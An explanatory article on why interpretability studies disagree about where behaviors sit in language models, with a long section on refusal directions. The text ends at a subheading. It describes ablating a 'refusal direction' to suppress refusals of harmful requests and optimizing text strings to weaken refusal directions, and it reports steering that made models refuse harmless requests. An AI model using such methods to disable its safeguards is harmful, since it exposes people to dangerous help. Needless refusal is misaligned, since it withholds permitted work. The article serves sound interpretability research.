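# Why interpretability papers reach conflicting conclusions about where behaviors live in networks

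## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Much current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers design the training process, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody decides in advance which part will do which job, so researchers have to find out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can start from the parts of the network and work out what each one does, or start from a concept or behavior and look for the parts responsible.

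Researchers who search a network for the source of a behavior usually end up making a localization claim, a statement that a behavior or a piece of information depends on a specific part of the network. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced the refusal of harmful requests to one direction in each of 13 chat models. Researchers have made similar claims about recalling facts and lying. Other studies of the same behaviors have found different locations, several locations or none. Whether two claims conflict depends on the kind of location each one is about and the kind of experiment that supports it.

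### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In CodeLlama-7B, a mid-sized model for writing code, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer changes it by adding to it. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, layer $l$ does this in two steps:

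$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ as it enters the layer. The attention step takes in every position up to $i$. It consists of several attention heads, components that move information between token positions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, split each head into two units, one that determines which earlier positions count and one that determines what the head copies from them. The MLP step takes in position $i$ alone and transforms it. (The equations leave out some details, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps.)

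After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to the answer. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and a natural score is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to this difference whatever the other components do. Largely for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other scores in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

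### Different kinds of place

"Where" can mean at least five things in this setting:

- a layer, such as layer 14 of 32
- a component, such as one attention head or one MLP
- a token position, such as the last word of the prompt or a comma in the middle
- a direction, a vector in activation space that stands for a concept or controls a behavior
- a set of weights, the stored numbers that produce the activations.

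Researchers can locate a behavior at particular words in the input, in a subset of the network's components, or in a direction in its activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did all three for sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 small made-up movie reviews. Each review contained one adjective and one verb, either both positive (such as "incredible" and "enjoyed") or both negative (such as "horrible" and "hated"), and ended with the words "This movie is". The researchers looked for what determines whether the model continues with a word like "great" or "terrible". They found sentiment information at the adjective and the verb, and also at the later word "movie", which has no tone of its own. They also found a circuit (a subset of components that together carry out the task) of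 nine attention heads, and a single direction that accounted for most of the circuit's effect.

In a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, commas mattered too. The prompts were short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of the two feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced activations with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. Replacing activations at the phrases about parties but not at their commas cut the logit difference by 38 percent. Replacing them only at the commas cut it by 37 percent, and replacing them at both cut it by 75 percent.

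This one study could have produced four papers, each locating the behavior in a different place (the adjective, the comma, a group of heads or a direction), and all four would have been right. Two localization claims contradict each other only if they name the same kind of place, for the same model and task, and at least one implies that its place is the only one or the main one. Many apparent disputes don't meet these conditions. But papers often do imply that their place is the main one, sometimes only in the title, which makes real disagreement possible.

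Neurons, attention heads and layers may also be the wrong units for locating a behavior. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may extend over several layers. If a representation does, a study that tests one layer at a time can find small effects in several layers but no large effect in any. They add that most work describes activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them. A paper about activations and a paper about weights may therefore describe different stages of one process.

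### Reading, removing and replacing

Researchers find these places with three basic operations.

Reading means training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. If a probe can tell positive from negative reviews using the activations at layer 10, information about sentiment is present there, but this does not show that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal evidence from probing as weak and the evidence from interventions as strong.

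Researchers remove part of a network by ablating it. They overwrite a component's output, or one direction in the activations, and check whether the behavior persists. The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from another input.

Replacing an activation with one from another run is called activation patching. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They might, for example, run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Causal tracing, a well-known variant used to study factual recall, creates the second input by adding random noise to the first. Steering is a loosely related method in which the researcher adds a direction to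 the activations to push the model's behavior one way.

Ablating or steering along a direction requires having one. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. It needs a contrast set, two groups of prompts chosen to differ in the behavior under study. If $P$ is a set of positive reviews, $N$ a set of negative ones, and $a_x$ the activation for review $x$ at a fixed layer and token position, then

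$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

Write $\hat{r}$ for the same vector scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of $r$ to an activation, and directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along $\hat{r}$:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{directional ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for positive reviews and (1, 1) for negative reviews. The difference in means is (2, 0), so $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0). For a review with activation (2.5, 4), directional ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with $\alpha = 1$ gives (4.5, 4). Neither changes the second entry, which is unrelated to sentiment in this example.

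In the example, ablation sets the sentiment entry to 0, but a neutral review would have an entry near 2, halfway between the two averages. At 0, the review looks more negative than the average negative review. To erase the sentiment rather than reverse it, a researcher would have to set the entry to 2. Papers that "ablate a direction" do not all make the same choice, and the choice can affect their results.

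Tigges and colleagues ablated a sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b at every token and layer, using movie reviews that the model had classified perfectly. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent, so the drop was specific to the sentiment direction. Ablating that direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percent, about half of the full effect.

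### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

Ablation and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, even when both are done correctly. Suppose two components, A and B, each add 1 to the residual stream on a clean prompt, which produces the behavior, and 0 on a corrupted prompt, which does not. The behavior appears if their sum reaches a threshold.

If the threshold is 1, ablating A on the clean prompt leaves a sum of 1 and the behavior survives, so A is not necessary. Patching A's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt raises the sum from 0 to 1 and the behavior appears, so A is sufficient. Both results also hold for B.

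With a threshold of 2, the results reverse. Each component is necessary, because removing either one stops the behavior, but neither is sufficient, because restoring only one does not bring the behavior back.

| Threshold | Ablate one component on the clean prompt | Patch one clean component into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum is 1. Behavior survives, and neither component seems to matter. | Sum is 1. Behavior appears, and both components seem to matter. |
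| 2 | Sum is 1. Behavior stops, and both components seem to matter. | Sum is 1. Behavior stays absent, and neither component seems to matter. |

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same structure, in the form of logical OR and AND gates, to explain why the direction of patching matters. The term "activation patching" can refer to opposite experiments in different papers. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the part is necessary to maintain the behavior, so it belongs with ablation in the table.

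The toy network reproduces several other disagreements, including one that depends on which value replaces a component's output. With the threshold still at 1, ablating both components by setting their outputs to zero gives a sum of 0, and the behavior stops. But if half the prompts in the dataset are clean, each component's average output is 0.5. Replacing both outputs with their averages gives a sum of 1, so the behavior continues even though the only components that cause it have been ablated.

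The result of an automated search can also depend on the order in which it tests components, because it discards each one it can do without before testing the next. With the threshold at 1, a search that tests A first drops it and then has to keep B, whereas testing B first leaves A. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, name this dependence on search order as one source of randomness in the circuits that ACDC, a widely used search program, returns.

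The threshold can come from the researcher's score instead of the network. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of A and B minus 0.5. When the researcher scores by logit difference, each component contributes 1, and ablation and patching agree. Scoring by accuracy creates an OR gate, because the model is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens if either component is active. If 1.5 were subtracted instead of 0.5, both components would have to be active, and scoring by accuracy would create an AND gate.

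Real models contain structures like these. Chen and colleagues ran a noising search and a denoising search on GPT-2 small, using the "John and Mary" task, and sorted the connections between components by which search had found them. They labelled connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as ADDER, meaning that the contributions add up. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR result is weak evidence, since removing a connection that noising misses does little almost by definition. The AND result is more informative, as is the finding that OR connections came almost entirely from heads that earlier work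 had found to do the same job, while AND connections typically came from heads with different jobs.

The commas in the party stories look like the ADDER case, since the separate effects of 38 and 37 percent add up to the joint effect of 75 percent.

Some redundancy appears only when a researcher intervenes. In the "John and Mary" task, ablating one of the heads that copy the right name makes backup heads increase their output. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this increase offset about 70 percent of the loss, so ablation would reveal only about 30 percent of the original head's contribution.

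Whether a method finds a component also depends on where the component sits in the stack of layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already carries the result of everything upstream. A paper that used noising would report a circuit beginning in the earliest layer, while one that used denoising would report a single late neuron.

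### When two directions count as the same

Where papers name directions, the usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. A score of 0.1 may mean little in everyday data, but it can mean a good deal in a space with thousands of dimensions, because random vectors there are almost always nearly perpendicular. As *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes, the cosine between two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so random vectors typically score within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations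 from zero, so two vectors with that score are clearly related.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are far from identical. They are 60 degrees apart, and projecting out one removes only a quarter of the other's squared length. A paper that reports a cosine of 0.5 can truthfully stress either the similarity or the difference.

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to compute a sentiment direction from the same adjectives in GPT-2 small's first layer. The five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.005 to 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods gave noisy versions of one direction. But similar directions may differ in effect. In GPT-2 small, the difference in means and a direction trained to maximize the effect of patching had a cosine of 0.87. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping activations along the trained direction reversed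 the model's preference for 53.5 percent of real review phrases, compared with 17.4 percent for the difference in means. The cosine and the percentages come from different models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A low cosine between two papers' directions is also hard to interpret without knowing how much each direction varies with the data used to compute it. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, vectors computed from two random halves of the same data mostly had cosines of at least 0.91, but for some image concepts the cosines were between 0.45 and 0.84. If two halves of the same data give directions with a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 with another paper's direction is no evidence of disagreement.

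The larger problem is that the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule assumes vectors spread evenly in all directions, and real activations do not. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, note that two random activations from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports an uneven spread in some layers of almost every model tested, including speech and image models, though a few image models were exceptions.

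Averaging makes cosine similarity more misleading when vectors share only a constant component. Mitra and Kumar simulated vectors in 4,096 dimensions, each the sum of one shared vector of length 10 and independent random noise. By their formula, two such vectors have an expected cosine of about 0.02, but two averages of 100 vectors each have an expected cosine of about 0.71, because averaging reduces the noise and leaves the shared vector unchanged.

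A difference in means avoids this particular problem, because a constant present in both groups cancels in the subtraction. But if activations vary mainly along a few directions, differences between groups will tend to lie along those directions too, whatever the groups have in common. Random vectors confined to eight dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, so a cosine of 0.5 between two of them is unremarkable.

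The baseline should therefore come from data. In an early example, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in the same layer and subtracts it from the score of interest. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a direction with three sets of alternatives. The first set is purely random, and the second consists of random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The third is computed from the same prompt pairs as the original direction, but a coin toss for each pair decides which prompt counts as positive. The coin toss is meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about the procedure, which makes the third set the most demanding comparison in principle. However, *SteerCheck* cautions that directions in this set may still point partly the same way as the original.

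### The steps of a localization study

A typical study goes through the steps below, usually with some backtracking. Two careful teams can make different choices at every step, none of which is a mistake in itself.

The choice of prompts perhaps has the broadest effect, because patching can find only the parts that respond to what differs between the prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals parts that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian reveals parts that process language. Padding can also change where a behavior appears to be located. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each statement about parties, the importance of the full stop relative to the phrase before it rose from 0.29 with no extra tokens to 1.15 with 22, so the main location shifted from the phrase to the full stop.

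| Step | Choice | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | What differs between the two groups, and what stays fixed | The study finds parts that respond to this difference and misses parts that respond equally to both groups. |
| Read activations | Layers, token positions and components to examine, and the method for turning activations into a probe or direction | A study that reads only the last token cannot find information at a comma. |
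| Intervene | Ablation, noising, denoising or steering; the replacement value; one part at a time or several together | Redundant parts seem unimportant under ablation, and parts that work only together seem unimportant under denoising. |
| Score | Logit difference, probability, accuracy or a judgment of the generated text | Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. |
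| Choose a model | Size, family and type of training | A place in one model may have no counterpart in another. |

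## Refusal: one direction or several

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusals are easy to provoke and fairly easy to recognize, so many researchers have tried to locate refusal inside models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a single refusal direction per model. Other papers have since reported regions of directions, a separate direction for harmfulness, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. In all of this work, researchers add or remove a direction to measure what it represents.

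### The single-direction claim

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. For each model, they computed several directions as differences in mean activation between the two sets and kept one. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

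These experiments show that each model has a direction with both effects, but not that it has only one, since nobody looked for a second. Arditi and colleagues called their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. But the phrase "a single direction" in their title is easy to read as claiming that no other direction has both effects, and much of the later dispute is about that stronger claim.

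The researchers also left open what the direction means, and noted that it could stand for harm or danger. Their prompts could not show whether it represents harm or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, and the researchers dropped likely exceptions from the validation and test sets. In such data, a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts also separates refused from answered ones.

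### How one vector was chosen

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a template, which adds a few tokens after the text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference in means at each of these post-instruction positions in every layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidate vectors.

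They tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out prompts. A candidate qualified if adding it made refusal more likely than not, and if removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. It also had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers, because a later direction might only block particular words, such as the "I" in "I cannot". They chose the qualifying candidate whose removal lowered refusal most.

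The chosen vectors came from very different layers and from different token positions. Llama-2 70B's vector came from layer 21 of 80, and Qwen 72B's from layer 62 of 80. Nine models' vectors came from the last token of the prompt, and three came from the fifth from last. The vectors' effects also varied in strength. The selection score was the log-odds that the reply would begin with a typical refusal word, where zero means even odds. Adding the vector brought the average score on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B, though both vectors passed the test for sufficiency.

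Picking the best of 160 vectors does not show how well the second-best would have done. The source layer is only where the highest-scoring vector came from, which need not be where refusal is determined, and another selection criterion might lead to a different layer. *COSMIC* (2025) presents a method that chooses the direction and layer from cosine similarities, without using the model's output, and its directions steer about as well.

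A 2026 replication on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested whether the layer that the refusal direction is taken from is special. Layer 12 gave the strongest direction, as it had in Llama-3 8B. The replication then removed each layer's own difference in means from that layer, first in all 32 layers and then in all except layer 12. Leaving layer 12 unmodified changed the outcome for about one prompt in 100. The author concluded that refusal is redundant across layers.

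A simpler explanation is that whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 13. If the two layers have similar directions, ablating at layer 13 removes most of what the experiment left in place at layer 12. The result would then look the same whether or not layer 12 mattered. The experiment does show that ablation can skip the layer identified as the source and still have the same effect, which is a good reason not to treat that layer as the location of refusal.

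### Cones of directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searches for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. The method starts from a random vector and makes small adjustments that each raise the vector's score. A vector scores well if adding it increases refusal and removing it decreases refusal without changing the replies to harmless prompts.

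They then looked for whole regions of such vectors in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ so that every mixture with non-negative weights would also have the three properties:

$$R_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone. In two dimensions, it is a quarter of a plane and contains infinitely many directions. The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 random vectors from it. They reported working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. As the researchers added dimensions, the weakest vectors became weaker, and sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, a fifth dimension brought no benefit. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in Qwen 2.5 14B and only 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

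The cones refute the claim that only one direction controls refusal. But they are compatible with what Arditi and colleagues tested, because each direction in a cone controls refusal by itself.

The trained directions were also somewhat more specific to refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed their direction, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models. They thought this might be because the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues found that accuracy fell 40 percent less on average when they removed their trained directions instead. Part of the original loss therefore came from using a difference in means, which also picks up any other difference between the two groups of prompts.

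### Whether many directions mean many mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. A cone alone is not enough to support this, as a small example shows.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 3.5. Harmful prompts produce (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0), which lies along the first entry. The two groups don't differ at all in the second entry, yet changing it works too:

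| Intervention | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1), sum 4: refuses | (1, 1), sum 2: answers |
| Set first entry to 0 | (0, 1), sum 1: answers | (0, 1), sum 1: answers |
| Set second entry to 0 | (3, 0), sum 3: answers | (1, 0), sum 1: answers |
| Add 2 to first entry | (5, 1), sum 6: refuses | (3, 1), sum 4: refuses |
| Add 2 to second entry | (3, 3), sum 6: refuses | (1, 3), sum 4: refuses |

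Every direction between these two passes the same tests, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. But it has only one refusal mechanism, which compares one sum with one threshold.

Wollschläger and colleagues did not rely on the cones alone. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions can interact in this way because each layer computes its output from the whole stream. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the activation at layer $l$ and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ for the activation there when the direction $\mu$ has been removed throughout the model. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

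$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

Two directions are independent in this sense if removing one does not change how strongly the activations express the other. The researchers trained new directions with a penalty for violating this independence and found several that still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusal more than removing one. Combining differences in means from several layers did not have this effect. The researchers took these results as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

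The two-entry model behaves the same way. Zeroing one entry leaves the other unchanged, and in a vector with thousands of entries the cosines would barely change. Zeroing both lowers the sum more than zeroing one. Extra differences in means have no further effect, because they all lie along the first entry. So two directions can be representationally independent and still contribute to the same later step.

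To show that there are two mechanisms, a study would need evidence that different inputs or components set the two values, or that the values act through different later steps. Wollschläger and colleagues provided part of this evidence by optimizing strings of text that weakened one of the independent directions. This shows that the input can influence that direction, but not that ordinary harmful requests do. They also acknowledge that training all their directions on the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They had generated those replies by steering with the difference in means, so they trained each new direction to reproduce the effects of the old one.

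### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the direction represents. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They tested whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

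How the activations grouped depended on the token. At the last token of the user's text, they grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was still close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Arditi and colleagues had searched only the template tokens. In Llama-3 8B, their vector came from the token directly after the user's text, so a study that used activations from one token earlier could have found harmfulness instead.

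Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's text. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals, as did adding the refusal direction. To distinguish the two directions, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the models answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

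The first of these results is the stronger evidence. A direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must do something else. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take it to mean that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. But "No" is also more like a refusal than the other permitted word, so a direction that promotes refusal words would favor it regardless of the model's judgment. Answering "No" to a question about harm also isn't the same as declining to answer it.

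Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their representation of harmfulness. This would be surprising if harmfulness and refusal were the same thing, so it is further evidence that models represent them separately.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that a model should not simply comply with, or tends to refuse by mistake. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, questions that treat the model as a person, tasks beyond its abilities, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, the researchers computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B as the difference in means between 32 prompts from the set and 32 benign ones. Ten of the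 11 sets used the same pool of benign prompts, so differences among those ten directions came from the prompts in the sets themselves.

In Gemma, the cosine similarities between directions for different kinds of refusal were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero. Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the differences between kinds, though the topics or wording of the prompts could explain part of them.

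Joad and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment in Gemma with 128 prompts per kind, or all they had if there were fewer, and the refusal rates changed by at most 4 percentage points. This check is less informative than the cosines because the steering was so strong that Gemma refused nearly everything with either set of directions, so a difference could hardly show.

The same problem affects their main result. They found that steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, and concluded that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses. At the strength they report for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 percent of the benign ones. When refusal rates are that high, directions with quite different effects would look alike. With steering 60 percent as strong, refusals of benign prompts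 ranged from 47 percent for the missing-information direction to 100 percent for crime, hate speech and professional advice. In Qwen, steering along the missing-information direction left refusals at about 50 percent, the same as without steering. So the finding holds for most of the directions at high strength, and less well otherwise.

Steering along these directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it cite its own limits in every refusal, even when the request was harmful. The effect was weaker in other models, and Llama and Qwen most often cited safety under the same kind of steering.

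Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. On a test set that mixed all 11 kinds, removing the direction for one kind eliminated between 1 and 74 percent of refusals in Qwen, depending on the kind, and at most 14 percent in Gemma. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds accounted for most refusals in all three models, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of a large shared component. They also write that removing the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with their result on the mixed set, where removing it eliminated fewer than 2 percent of Gemma's refusals, although about 65 percent of the prompts concerned safety or content policy. Their choice of layers may be part of the reason, since they report searching for the best layer to ablate in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the effects were smallest.

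To explain the shared component, they used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of prompt, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists. This overlap may be inflated. So few features are active at any token that a list of 1,000 could include many that never fire, and ties could put the same inactive features in every list. A shared feature also may not have a single meaning. A language model labeled one feature as harmful public messages in the combined data and as requests involving unsupported media in another set.

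Joad and colleagues also separated harmfulness from refusal, but used a different method from Zhao and colleagues. They computed a direction by comparing benign prompts that the model had refused with benign prompts that it had answered. Both groups are harmless, so this direction should reflect refusal alone. Its cosine with the usual direction, which is computed from refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones, was only about 0.10. The equivalent direction within harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual one. These results suggest that the usual direction has a lot to do with harmfulness, even though the researchers read it near the end of the prompt, where the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found reflect refusal.

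This conflict is real, but it doesn't settle whether refusal has one direction or several. Benign prompts that a model refuses are scarce and probably unusual in other ways. The direction computed from them was less stable than the usual one, with a cosine of 0.77 between halves of the data versus 0.92. That much noise would not reduce a high cosine to 0.10, but an unusual set of prompts might.

### Counting refusals

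All these results depend on deciding which replies are refusals. Arditi and colleagues searched each reply for any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They knew this method makes mistakes. When they asked one model for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. The reply contained none of the phrases, but it wasn't harmful either. They therefore added a second score from a model trained to detect harmful content.

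In the replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the keyword list flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless requests as refusals before any intervention. The author read the replies and found that none was a refusal. Several of the requests were incomplete. For example, one asked the model to categorize a news article but didn't include it, so the model said it couldn't help and asked for the article. After an ablation, the list also flagged a reply that complied with a harmful request, because the reply contained the phrase "cannot be overstated". The list was broader than the one from 2024, so the 15 percent error rate does not carry over to the original paper.

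The reply about the missing article may or may not be an error, depending on the definition of refusal. Joad and colleagues include requests with missing information among their 11 kinds that call for non-compliance. If one team counts such replies as refusals and another counts them as scoring mistakes, they will report different refusal rates for the same outputs.

Keyword counts can also hide differences. The three ablations in the replication had almost equal keyword counts, but one clearly differed from the others in the log-odds of a refusal at the start of the reply. Newer papers mostly use a trained classifier or a language model as judge, which avoids the crudest mistakes but makes the results depend on the judge's criteria for refusal.

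### How many directions are needed

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to measure how many directions refusal requires. They define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A language model judged the replies, and incoherent replies counted as failures.

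They studied two types of refusal with two contrast sets, which differ in more than the reason for refusing:

| | Safety refusal | Refusal in general contexts |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the groups | The request, harmful or harmless | The reply, refusing or affirmative |
| What stays fixed | Little, since the topics differ too | The question, which is always harmless |
| Where they read the activation | End of the request, before any reply | End of the finished reply |
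| Main source of refusals in the test | Harmful requests | An instruction to refuse everything |

Removing one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals in both models, and removing more helped little. For refusals in general contexts, removing even five was not enough. It had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it affected refusals but also made the text incoherent. Removing the safety refusal directions did little to suppress refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything.

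The safety result fits both the single direction and the cones. Wang and colleagues measured the smallest number of directions that works, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for the largest region in which every direction works. One direction can be enough even if infinitely many would each work. Wang and colleagues also found that different ways of computing a direction produced different vectors with similar effects.

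One method, principal component analysis, did not give effective control in Llama. It subtracts the average difference between the groups before finding the main directions of variation, and that average difference is the vector Arditi and colleagues used. A paper that relied on this method alone might have reported that Llama has no single refusal direction.

In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang et al. (2025) computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in one language in which the model had safety training, and found that it carried over to other languages. This suggests that changing the language of the prompts affects the direction less than changing what the two groups of prompts contrast.

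The result for general refusal is less clear. Activations at the end of a finished reply may represent that the text was a refusal, rather than what led the model to refuse. If so, Wang and colleagues had the wrong directions, and the experiment does not show that general refusal needs more than five. The results in Llama support this explanation. With one of the methods, control stopped improving after three directions, while removing directions had little effect however many they removed. If the only problem were too few directions, control should have kept improving.

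The model in that test may also have refused because it was following instructions, since the prompt told it to refuse everything and it could attend to that instruction at every token. Joad and colleagues induced refusals with single directions from several kinds of non-compliance unrelated to safety, but they read those directions before the reply began. The two papers differ in both the contrast and the reading position, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Comparing harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse, and reading both at the last token of the prompt, would separate the two explanations.

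## How much the answer changes with a new sample of prompts

Most of the disagreements over refusal came from researchers' deliberate choices, such as which prompts to contrast. But two teams that make the same choices can still get different answers if each collects its own prompts. A localization result is a statistical estimate with a margin of error, like a poll result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that papers on circuits rarely report this margin.

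### How small errors become different circuits

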